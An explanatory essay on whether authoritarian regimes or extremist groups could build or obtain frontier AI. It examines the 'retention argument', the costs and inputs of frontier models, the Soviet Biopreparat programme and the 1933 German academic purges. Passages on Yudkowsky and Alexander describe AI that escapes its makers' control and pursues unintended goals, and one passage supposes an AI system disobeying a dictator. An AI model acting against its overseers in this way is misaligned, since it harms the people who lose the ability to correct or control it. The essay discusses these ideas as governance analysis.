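# Could authoritarian regimes or extremist groups build and use advanced AI?

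## What the question is and what building advanced AI requires

Whether authoritarian regimes or extremist groups could build and use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question in AI governance, the study of who controls AI and under what rules. Advanced AI here means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies make these systems, most of them in the United States and some in China. An authoritarian regime is a government that concentrates power in a leader or party and allows limited private freedom. Some writers, including Althaus and co-authors in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fear what a dictatorship or a fanatical movement would do with such AI.

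People often argue that authoritarian regimes and extremist groups will never build advanced AI, because frontier AI takes rare scientists, who flee purges, work badly in fear and produce poor science when a doctrine dictates the results. This can be called the retention argument, since it depends on whether the regime or group can retain its experts. To test it, we first have to separate "could they have advanced AI?" into several questions about several kinds of actor.

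### Building, obtaining and using

An actor builds frontier AI when it trains a model with its own staff on computing hardware it controls. It obtains frontier AI when it gains access to a model that someone else trained, whether by paying for access, downloading a model the developer has published, or stealing one. It might also use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. An actor uses frontier AI when it applies a model to a task such as surveillance, propaganda or weapons design.

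The retention argument applies only to building AI. Even if it is right, a regime that has driven out all its AI researchers can still try to buy, copy or steal what others have made. Evidence suggests that companies already copy from one another. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds that these customers probably include other AI laboratories training on Claude's answers.

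To use a model, somebody has to supply the chips to run it, connect it to the files or machines it is supposed to work on, and act sensibly on its output. A ruler whose subordinates are afraid to bring him bad news may feed false reports to an excellent model. A group of twenty people could never train a frontier model but might still do serious damage with somebody else's. Althaus and co-authors emphasize this possibility because in the past a small group could do only limited harm unless it controlled a state, and sufficiently powerful AI might remove that condition.

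### Four kinds of actor

Althaus and co-authors, following the political scientist Juan Linz, place political systems on a spectrum from open to closed. Liberal democracies are at the open end, authoritarian regimes are in the middle, and totalitarian regimes are at the closed end. Totalitarian regimes are authoritarian regimes that also enforce an ideology throughout public and private life. Stalin's Soviet Union and wartime Nazi Germany are the standard examples, and North Korea is the clearest current one.

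The middle of that line is too broad for this question because it includes two kinds of regime that treat experts very differently. One is the technocratic one-party state, where a party monopolises power but chooses many of its officials and policies for their results. China since Mao's death is the most important example for AI. Althaus and co-authors describe its government as a "pragmatic technocracy" that still enforces ideological conformity. They guess that 5% to 25% of the Communist Party's more than 100 million members are true believers and that most of the rest are careerists.

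The other is the personal dictatorship. It is usually what political scientists call a neo-patrimonial state, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where a ruler governs through personal loyalty and institutions stay weak. Doctrine may matter little in such a country. Scientists have more to fear from the ruler's suspicion, and the ruler may have no ministry capable of managing a ten-year technical project.

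The fourth kind of actor is the small extremist group, which usually has no territory, tax revenue or universities. Such groups often show ideological fanaticism, meaning certainty in a doctrine combined with hatred of outsiders and readiness to use any means, including violence. Regimes can be fanatical too, so the term describes a mindset that any of the four types can have. Islamic State (ISIS) was an unusually powerful extremist group. In 2014 it held cities in Iraq and Syria, probably had tens of thousands of fighters at its peak, and may have had a budget of around $2 billion.

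An answer for one of these actors does not apply to the next because they differ in the things the retention argument depends on, including people's ability to leave and the actor's wealth. North Korea stops its people from leaving, as Nazi Germany did during the war, while a clandestine cell can threaten a defector but has no border to close. China's economy is worth about $20 trillion a year, whereas Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, the three authoritarian states that Althaus and co-authors consider clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, together produce about 0.5% of world output.

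Doctrine varies just as much. Nazi ideology marked out many of Germany's own physicists as enemies. What Germany lost by expelling them is good evidence about regimes that hate part of their scientific elite, but rather poor evidence about a party that wants its scientists and pays them well. Likewise, if Chinese laboratories reach the frontier, that does not make a North Korean or Islamic State model any more likely. A country can also change type while keeping its name and ruling party, as China did after Mao, so a historical case should specify the period as well as the country.

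### What goes into a frontier model

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called model weights. Training starts with random weights, and the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. A program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over trillions of fragments of text and computer code produces a model that has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on grades from people or software, and on problems whose solutions a machine can check. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on suitable hardware.

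The work takes five inputs: people, compute, data, power and money.

**Researchers and engineers** decide what to try, design the model, test ideas in small experiments, choose and clean the data, keep many thousands of chips working in sync, and judge whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug. Much of this work relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and contact with experts and cannot fully get from documents.

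Anthropic and OpenAI, which both build advanced AI, each employ several thousand people. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic had to publish before selling shares to the public. The figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, come from press reports. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report with two unnamed sources, gave about 4,500 employees in March and a plan to reach about 8,000. Palazzolo, who keeps an organisation chart of the company for The Information, still had roughly 4,500 in July. All of these counts include salespeople, lawyers and office managers, so the number of people needed to build the models is smaller, but no published figure for it is available at either company.

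Such people are expensive. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic's personnel costs came to $4.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and that stock made up nearly two-thirds of the latest quarter's total. By the end of September, holders of the company's stock options had $119 billion in paper gains.

**Compute** means the chips and processing power that train and run AI. Developers pack thousands of specialised chips into data centres, and compute is their largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on chips, data centres and power between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. It spent nearly $10 billion in the next three months, according to *The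 finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry; in all of 2023 it had spent $433 million. These sums cover serving paying customers as well as training, and a regime that wanted a model only for itself could skip much of the serving.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together were probably using less than half. A latecomer might therefore be able to obtain some of the remaining compute, though American export controls restrict which chips China can buy.

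**Data** is the material a model learns from, such as web pages, books, code, images, and recordings of people doing tasks. Developers increasingly add synthetic data, which other models generate. **Power** is the electricity that runs and cools the chips. A training run can last for months, so the supply has to be very large and steady, and an actor that owns the chips may still lack the power to run them.

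**Money** pays for the other four, and the cost of a model depends on which expenses are counted. The narrow figure covers only the final training run, which produces the released version. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run to date. By July 2026 it was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a final run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. All these figures are outside estimates with a wide margin of error.

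The full cost of development is far higher, because most of the work happens before the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that, $500 million, went into the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for work such as experiments at different scales, synthetic data and basic research. This estimate is also a reconstruction, based on press reports of OpenAI's total compute bill and Epoch AI's own costing of the models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025.

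Even rough figures show how much these actors differ in their ability to pay for advanced AI. OpenAI's estimated spending on research compute in 2024 was two and a half times the annual budget of Islamic State at its height. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic spends nearly $40 billion a year on compute. That is more than the entire economy of North Korea, which Althaus and co-authors put at $30 billion, but only 0.2% of China's national output.

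### The retention argument, step by step

Written out for a particular actor, the retention argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI needs many rare experts.
2. Those experts can leave, or can stay and withhold effort.
3. Repression and doctrine make them do so.
4. Nothing else can replace them.
5. So the actor fails to build frontier AI.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same actor over the same period. Every laboratory loses people, even in free countries, so the argument also requires that the actor lose enough of them, or enough of their effort, to fall below what the project needs.

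The claim that building advanced AI requires many rare experts would be weaker if a team of a few hundred reached the frontier, or if a laboratory got there mostly with fresh graduates it had trained itself. Staff totals like Anthropic's 5,300 cannot settle this, since they do not show who was indispensable. It is also unclear whether needing fewer experts would help a regime, because two hundred people are easier to house, flatter and guard than five thousand, but losing twenty of them would do more harm.

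Exit rules, passports and emigration records make it fairly easy to check whether experts can leave. It is much harder to tell whether they are withholding effort, because a frightened researcher who picks safe, dull problems will look busy to a supervisor, and perhaps to a historian. The best evidence against this premise would therefore be a difficult technology that was built by people who could not leave and that matched what free rivals were building at the time.

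The next premise is that repression causes experts to leave. Emigration alone does not establish this, because researchers also leave poor democracies for better pay. Evidence against it would include experts who could leave but stayed under real repression, out of patriotism or for money and status. It would also include a regime that kept its experts by shielding their research programme from the ideological control it imposes elsewhere. Emigration figures from before and after a purge, compared with those from a similar country that had no purge, would be better evidence than memoirs, for or against the premise.

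If a programme lost its leading people and recovered by training successors at home, hiring foreigners or copying methods from abroad, that would be evidence against the claim that nothing can replace the experts. Epoch AI's cost estimates are relevant to copying because, as Epoch AI points out, if most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns this from the leader could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Tacit knowledge is a reason to doubt that a competitor could learn all of it without the people who found it. AI might also substitute for experts. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

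Finally, "fails" can mean that the actor never builds a frontier model, or that it builds one three years late, when the frontier has moved on. A three-year delay may be acceptable to a regime that wants to watch its own citizens, but may be no better than never for one that wants to overtake a rival. A country without chips or electricity would fail even if all its scientists were loyal, so a collapsed programme supports the retention argument only if it had the other inputs but lacked the people.

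## Why such regimes and movements might pursue AI without restraint

The retention argument reassures people because they expect authoritarian regimes and extremist groups to do worse things with advanced AI than other developers would. Every developer takes risks, so that expectation needs its own justification. The usual argument is that powerful AI offers a ruler or a movement something an elected government doesn't need, that fewer people can stop them from pursuing it, and that certainty in a doctrine makes the dangers look smaller. Restraint here means declining or delaying something dangerous that one is able to do.

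### What powerful AI offers a ruler

A dictator needs police to watch the population, officials to run the censorship, and soldiers willing to fire on a crowd. Any of them might refuse, and nonviolent protest movements have brought down many governments. Althaus and co-authors expect advanced AI to make such resistance harder by strengthening surveillance, propaganda and censorship. A ruler with these tools would also need fewer willing subordinates.

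The most totalitarian regimes were hard to remove from inside even without AI. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the regimes founded in North Korea in 1948 and Iran in 1979 were still in power when Althaus and co-authors wrote. Althaus and co-authors also raise the more speculative possibility that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) might extend a dictator's life indefinitely, so that death would no longer end his rule as it ended Stalin's and Mao's.

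AI might also protect a weak state from its enemies. Other countries leave North Korea alone partly because it can threaten them with enormous damage, although its economy is tiny. A regime that fears invasion could see AI-designed weapons as another deterrent. An extremist movement might see AI as a way to make such threats without first capturing a state.

Dictators and elected governments both want better weapons and faster growth. A dictator has an additional motive to pursue AI, because it might free him from relying on people who could remove him from power.

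### Fewer people who can stop a project

In a democracy, a court can halt a government programme, a legislature can cut its budget, a newspaper can expose it and voters can replace the people who approved it. Employees can resign and explain why in public. These checks are slow and often fail, but in a closed regime most of them don't exist or are controlled by the ruler.

Full democracies spend on average about 40% less on their militaries than authoritarian regimes do, according to figures that Althaus and co-authors cite. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its national output on its armed forces and nuclear programme, although nearly half its people are malnourished. A government that faced elections probably could not keep this up for decades.

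Staff are also less likely to protest. Members of fanatical movements often compete to prove their loyalty by adopting more extreme views and punishing anyone who hesitates. An engineer in such a group who thought a model was unsafe would have good reason to keep quiet, even if the group had no secret police.

Dictators face some constraints, since they have to satisfy generals and party rivals and can run out of money. But these constraints protect other powerful people and do little for the public, which might suffer from an AI accident or the deliberate use of AI against it.

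### How certainty changes the price of a risk

An actor's willingness to take a risk depends on how likely it thinks success is, how much it values success and how much it minds failure. Suppose advisers tell a leader that a project has a 10% chance of killing a million people. A leader with ordinary doubts would probably need a very strong reason to go ahead. A true believer may be more willing. He may think the figure is too high because his doctrine guarantees victory. He may also expect a perfect society or salvation if the project works, and he may care little about the deaths if most of the victims would be outsiders.

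Althaus and co-authors find this pattern in Islamic State's 2014 war against a coalition supported by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars on its military. They attribute the group's decision to fight to ideological zeal.

The same certainty can ruin a project, though. Islamic State wasted resources holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it the site of the final battle. A movement that chose its research directions this way would waste its chips as well. The fanatics who lasted longest were often more realistic. Althaus and co-authors describe Hitler, Stalin and Mao as remarkably good at gaining power, partly because such leaders allow non-ideological thinking where they need results. A ruler who can think clearly about missiles can presumably also think clearly about whether an AI system might act against him. The effect of doctrine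 on risk-taking is therefore harder to predict than the effect of weak courts and a controlled press.

### How far fanatical regimes could get

Althaus and co-authors think ideological fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world, partly because it is weak today. The three states they consider clearly fanatical have about 2% of the world's population and only 0.5% of its output, while liberal democracies have roughly 75% of output. They consider it "next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI.

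They also expect fanatics to have trouble finding allies, because each doctrine treats the others as enemies. This isn't a firm rule, since Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years, and Iran, North Korea, China and Russia are now forming a loose alliance despite their different ideologies. Dogma also slows science, and most people would rather live in a freer and richer country. Since these handicaps add up over time, fanatics' prospects get worse the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. If fanatics somehow built it first, the handicaps might take effect too late to matter.

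Their reasons for pessimism are mostly about how quickly this could change. China's progress could erode the American lead in AI, and the United States might not remain a liberal democracy. Most fanatical movements that gained power took it by force, and AI might make coups easier. New movements can also grow very fast. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded. Once in power, fanatics tend to put weapons ahead of other spending, and people are more likely to believe their threats.

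Althaus and co-authors also take seriously an outcome between victory and defeat, in which several powers have advanced AI and fanatics permanently control a small share of the world. They cite a 74% forecast on the prediction website Metaculus that more than one power will share control of transformative AI. Other countries might then leave a fanatical regime alone, as they have North Korea, because the losses from intervening would be too great.

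The 0.5% figure leaves out China and Russia, whose economies are far larger, because Althaus and co-authors see concerning ideological tendencies in both but consider them far from truly fanatical. It should therefore offer little reassurance to someone who worries about any dictatorship having advanced AI. The figure is also better evidence about building AI than about obtaining it, since stealing a model would cost much less.

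One pessimistic argument, that fanatics might gain an advantage by doing things other people's morals forbid, looks rather weak. Althaus and co-authors themselves note that lethal experiments on prisoners in Nazi Germany and in Japan's Unit 731 brought those regimes no large benefit. Cruelty increased the harm they caused far more than it increased their capabilities.

### Terrorists, dictators and careless researchers

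Some early writers on AI safety thought that worrying about terrorists and dictators was a distraction. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on how to control a superintelligent machine, responded to people who asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He answered that the solar system would be covered in tiny copies of the Qur'an.

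The joke reflected Yudkowsky's view that an AI would pursue whatever goal its makers had actually given it, which could be very different from the one they intended. Well-meaning researchers who trained an AI to make people smile might get a solar system full of tiny smiley faces. He thought such an AI would kill everyone, just as one built by terrorists would, and that academic and corporate researchers were far more likely to build one first. He wrote that he would worry about terrorists when he had finished worrying about the researchers.

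The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument eleven years later in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). OpenAI had just announced that it would share its research with everyone, and the journalist Steven Levy asked its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that if many people had AIs, they would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Alexander didn't expect anyone to control the first superintelligence, so he wrote that people should "cry tears of joy" if Dr. Evil managed to use one at all.

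Alexander was more afraid of "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't want to hurt anybody but wants to finish first. Safety testing might take years, so a developer who skips it will win any fair race. Alexander argued that if careful researchers publish what they know, the most careless person in the world can use it immediately and so determines how fast AI is developed.

How much developers' beliefs matter depends on whether they can control the AI they build. If they can't, their carelessness matters far more than their beliefs. If they can, the AI will do what its owner wants, so it matters a great deal who the owner is. Althaus and co-authors worry about the second possibility. They point out that an AI aligned with Stalin would be very unlikely to produce a utopia, and they think the worst futures may come from obedient AI controlled by fanatics. Yudkowsky's guess about who would lead has held up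 well, since companies make today's frontier models. But he was talking about who would be first, and a regime that came second with a controllable system could still do terrible things with it.

Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were good enough to solve the technical problem of controlling an AI. He reasoned that they would have needed caution, a scientific education and the ability to notice their own mistakes, and so might begin to wonder whether they were wrong about other things. In his story, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence, and then decide to follow it themselves. He meant this as a thought experiment about fair procedures, but it suggests a more general hope that people able to build dangerous technology would be too sensible to misuse it. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt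 this.

### Biopreparat

President Nixon ended the United States' offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the country destroyed its stocks over the next few years while journalists watched. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to do the opposite. Zilinskas, who spent years interviewing former Soviet weapons scientists, gives the fullest account of that decision in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the development of modern biotechnology for military purposes and the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. It was already violating the treaty when it signed, and it then greatly expanded its programme.

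Estimates of the programme's size vary a lot. The highest comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat. According to his figures, reported in Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999) in Issues in Science and Technology, about 70,000 people worked on biological weapons across several state institutions. Of these, 40,000 worked at Biopreparat, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. *Biological Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the whole programme at 25,000 to 32,000 people. The Spectator (1993) gave 25,000 for Biopreparat alone, with a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s. Even the lowest estimate, 25,000, is nearly five times Anthropic's present staff.

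According to the defectors' reports that Tucker used, Soviet military scientists studied about 50 disease agents and made weapons from about a dozen. From 1984 the top priority of Biopreparat's research institutes was to make diseases such as plague resistant to Western antibiotics. By 1987 Biopreparat could have produced 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if the government had ordered it to.

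Biopreparat pretended to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union had a large civilian biotechnology industry that made medicines and dietary supplements. In 1974 the government issued another edict promoting biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which gave ordinary institutes a reason to do related research. Zilinskas explains that Biopreparat reported secretly to a directorate of the armed forces' General Staff. The programme had a higher classification than nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons were legal. Most senior officers probably knew nothing about it. Between 1990 and 1993, researchers interviewed former Soviet planners about military strategy, and the two volumes they produced did not contain the word "biological".

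The secrecy survived a serious accident, an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. The affected neighbourhood was just downwind of a military biological weapons facility, but Soviet officials repeatedly blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute. Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of their 2012 book.

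The programme came to light because the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, lists him as the director of one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes. CISSM and the National Security Archive date his defection to October, while Zilinskas gives March. Britain shared his information with the United States, and the two governments repeatedly questioned the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to The Spectator, Gorbachev answered until August 1991 that he would look into the matter.

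Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in April 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it closed. Alibek defected that autumn. In September Russia agreed to let British and American visitors into the facilities, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had to deal with "a 20-year Soviet violation" of the treaty. But the military's own institutes stayed closed to outsiders, and since Vladimir Putin came to power Russia has denied that there ever was an offensive programme.

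No Soviet court, newspaper or legislature exposed Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. The retention argument concerns the skills a regime loses when experts leave, but those experts can also expose a secret programme. A regime that stops its scientists from leaving therefore removes one of the few checks on what they do.

The main motives seem to have been funding, institutional survival and rivalry with the United States, rather than fanaticism. Zilinskas thinks leading Soviet biologists wanted money for genetic engineering and knew that the surest way to get it was to promise new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. The armed forces habitually copied any new American military technology, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, told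 Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons, though some of the scientists found these briefings crude.

The United States had encouraged this suspicion with a deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to FAS. They admit that they could not establish for certain why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against, because the archives remain closed. The evidence for any single motive is incomplete, but rivalry and institutional self-interest explain more of what is known than Marxist doctrine does.

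### Regime type or competition?

Dictators have their own reasons to be careful with AI, because their power rests on obedience and an AI system might not obey them. A dictator might ban a system that an American company would sell. But a regime that fears a technology may still keep developing it. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, caught plague during an experiment and travelled to Moscow before he had symptoms. He infected two other people there, and all three died. Zilinskas reports that the Kremlin decided the institute was a danger to Moscow. It moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away, where the work continued.

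Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union when it set up Biopreparat, was afraid of nuclear weapons. A Soviet general recalled that he trembled when he had to decide in an exercise whether to use them. Brezhnev left military decisions to his defence minister, and a Soviet analyst quoted by Zilinskas said that there was then almost no political oversight of what the armed forces built. Fear led Brezhnev to stop thinking about the danger and another Soviet government to move it to an island, but the work continued in both cases. An AI system may be harder to isolate, and a ruler who believed that it threatened him personally might react differently.

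China has binding rules on AI, including content rules for models, so a one-party state can hold its companies back when it wants to. But the party that writes these rules can also change them or exempt its own agencies, so they are much weaker evidence that it would restrain itself.

Companies in democracies have been loosening their self-imposed restraints. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Alexander feared, since a developer that cares about safety still has to keep up with one that doesn't. Unlike with Biopreparat, journalists reported the change the same month.

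The best evidence that regime type matters comes from data on mass violence. Althaus and co-authors attribute 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian regimes and less than 3% to democracies. They are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications, and there were few democracies for much of that period. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. It is better evidence of how a regime might use AI against people than of whether it would take risks to build AI first.

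Around 1970, the United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept developing them. The two were rivals in the same contest, so competition alone can't explain the difference. But the United States considered biological weapons to have little military use, and it kept its nuclear arsenal. Some Soviet officers also thought biological weapons were unnecessary, but they lost the argument. American leaders were less scrupulous when they thought more was at stake in the Cold War. As Althaus and co-authors point out, they backed coups against elected governments in Iran, Guatemala and Chile.

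Competition therefore seems to predict better than regime type whether a government or company will start or speed up a dangerous project. Regime type seems to matter more for whether outsiders find out and whether anyone inside can stop it. These few cases can't prove this, and most involve weapons rather than AI. If this pattern holds, American and Chinese developers will both be reluctant to slow down alone, and Chinese promises will be harder to check. The 1972 convention had the same problem. According to Zilinskas, the weakness of its verification provisions became widely understood only after the Soviet programme came to light. An AI agreement that relied on each country's own declarations would be no stronger.

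## What expulsions and purges do to a country's research

Biopreparat kept working after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its main institutes, defected in 1989, but the retention argument is about much larger losses. The best-documented ones follow purges, in which a government dismisses, imprisons or kills people it considers disloyal or ideologically unfit. Nazi Germany mainly dismissed people from its universities, and most of them then emigrated, while Stalin's Soviet Union arrested its victims and shot many of them.

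### How the damage spreads

A purge first removes researchers and their unfinished work. Their papers preserve some of what they knew, but their colleagues lose their tacit knowledge, such as how to keep an unreliable instrument running or which promising ideas have already failed. Colleagues may lose the written work too. After the Soviet police arrested a group of Leningrad astronomers, a party loyalist denounced an institute for continuing to publish their results.

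The loss of teachers takes longer to show. A professor who loses his post in 1933 can't train the student who would have become a professor in 1945. The next cohort is smaller or less well trained, and it has to teach the one after it.

People whom the regime has not yet targeted may also leave. The German law of April 1933 exempted Jewish academics who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber and the applied mathematician Richard von Mises could have stayed under these rules but left anyway. The Nazis abolished the exemption in 1935.

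Emigrants also need somewhere to go. In April 1933 William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up a council to find posts for dismissed German scholars, and similar groups followed in the United States and elsewhere. Many famous scientists found jobs without this help, while older and less renowned ones had more trouble finding work. The scientists who could leave most easily were therefore often those whose loss did the most damage to German research.

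Researchers who stay become more careful. They may drop a risky topic, stop writing to foreign colleagues, or publish only uncontroversial work. After the Communist Party attacked relativistic cosmology (the study of the universe using Einstein's theory of gravity) in the late 1940s, Soviet astronomers published almost nothing on it until the 1960s, even though the government never formally banned it.

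### An illustration with invented numbers

If a field hires the same number of people each year and loses a fixed share of its members, its size settles at the number hired divided by that share, because departures then equal hires. For example, a field that hires 100 people a year and loses 5% of its members each year settles at 2,000 people. If repression raises the yearly loss to 15% and hiring stays the same, the field settles at about 667.

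The field would take years to shrink that far. In the first year it would lose 300 people and hire 100, leaving 1,800. About 1,260 would remain after five years and 930 after ten. A single bad year does less harm, because the field starts to grow back once the share of researchers leaving each year, a, returns to 5%. But a field that lost a fifth of its people at once would still be about 12% short ten years later.

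The formula treats hiring and losses as independent, but a purge that removes teachers also leaves fewer people to hire. If h fell to 50 while a stayed at 15%, the field would settle at about 333 people. A government could raise h by training more students or recruiting abroad.

The biggest problem with measuring a purge by head count is that a few researchers produce much of a field's output. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) counts 41 mathematicians whom German universities dismissed in 1933 and 1934. They made up 18.3% of the country's mathematics professors, a term the paper uses for everyone with the right to lecture. But they had written 31% of the professors' papers in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, or 47% when papers are weighted by later citations. They were also seven years younger on average than the colleagues who stayed, so Germany lost more years of future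 work than the head count suggests.

A regime that knew who its best researchers were and left them alone could dismiss many others with much less harm to its research. The Nazis mostly didn't try this, since their law selected people for dismissal by ancestry and politics.

### The German dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, about two months after Hitler took power, his government passed a law to purge the civil service. Most professors were civil servants, and later ordinances extended the law to other university staff. With some exemptions, it removed anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. Jews made up about 0.7% of the German population. The law also removed Communists and others whose politics the regime distrusted. An early study counted 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of all university researchers.

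Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody. Göttingen, one of the world's leading centres of mathematics and physics, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 40% of its physicists, but none of its chemists. In 1934 the mathematician David Hilbert reportedly told the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, that there was really no mathematics in Göttingen any more, after Rust asked how the subject was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence.

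These differences between departments gave economists a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some groups and not others, as a researcher would in a planned trial. It is normally hard to tell whether good professors produce good students or good students choose good professors. But in 1933 some students suddenly lost their professors for reasons unrelated to the students' ability. Waldinger compared them with students in departments that had no dismissals to estimate how much the professors had mattered.

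#### Doctoral students

Waldinger studied 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He rated each professor by the citations to his papers of 1925 to 1932 and averaged these ratings to measure each department's quality. He then estimated how changes in quality caused by the dismissals affected students' careers, allowing for lasting differences between departments and for anything that affected all students in a given year.

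He reports his results per standard deviation of department quality, which is roughly the gap between an average department and a clearly better one. A rise of that size made students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. Both effects are large, since only 24% of the whole sample published in such a journal and 19% became full professors. The same rise added 6.3 citations over a career, when the average student received about 11.

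The damage lasted because universities were slow to replace the people they had dismissed. There were few suitable candidates, and the German states, which paid the professors, did not want to pay a successor while still paying a pension to the person they had forced out. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) quotes a November 1934 letter to Rust in which the physicist Max Wien warned that 17 of 100 professorial chairs were empty, when ordinary retirements would have left two or three vacant.

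The study probably misses some of the harm, since it includes only people who completed a doctorate and not students who gave up when their supervisors left. But the shortage of young scientists also had causes other than the purge. German student numbers had been falling since 1931, partly because many graduates were unemployed and partly because few children had been born during the First World War.

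#### The professors who stayed

*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no effect on the later publications of the remaining professors when their own department lost colleagues, even outstanding ones. The study used data on all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who taught at German universities between 1925 and 1938, and compared people whose departments had lost colleagues with people whose departments hadn't.

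The 2009 draft also covered co-authors, wherever in Germany they worked. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. But scientists who had not written anything with the dismissed co-author in the previous four years published as much as before.

The result for departments is weaker than the result for students partly because professors rarely wrote papers with colleagues at their own university. Only about 4% of physics papers, 5% of chemistry papers and 3% of mathematics papers had two authors on the staff of the same university. Scientists discussed their work by letter with specialists elsewhere. Another abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* explains the contrast by saying that young researchers depend on their own department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it.

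Waldinger compares departments in the same year, so his method would also miss any harm that reduced output equally across the country, such as harm from fear or isolation. He also counts only the work of people who stayed. If Göttingen's remaining mathematicians published as much as before, the comparison would show no damage, even though Germany had lost everything their ten former colleagues would have written there. Waldinger has no doubt that the dismissals harmed German universities overall.

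An AI laboratory is probably more like a group of co-authors than a 1930s mathematics department, because its researchers work on the same code and models. Losing some of them might therefore hurt the others' work more than the department result suggests. But the co-author figures come from a draft and describe teams far smaller than those that build frontier AI.

### Scientists, buildings and the countries that gained

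German universities lost scientists in 1933 and many buildings in the Second World War, when Allied bombs destroyed some science facilities and spared others. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) used these two shocks to compare how much research depends on people and on physical capital, such as laboratories and equipment. A 10% loss of scientists reduced scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not last. Losing the most productive scientists did the most harm.

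This is probably the best quantitative evidence that lost experts are hard to replace. New appointments did not make up for the people dismissed in 1933, even though new buildings made up for the ones that were bombed.

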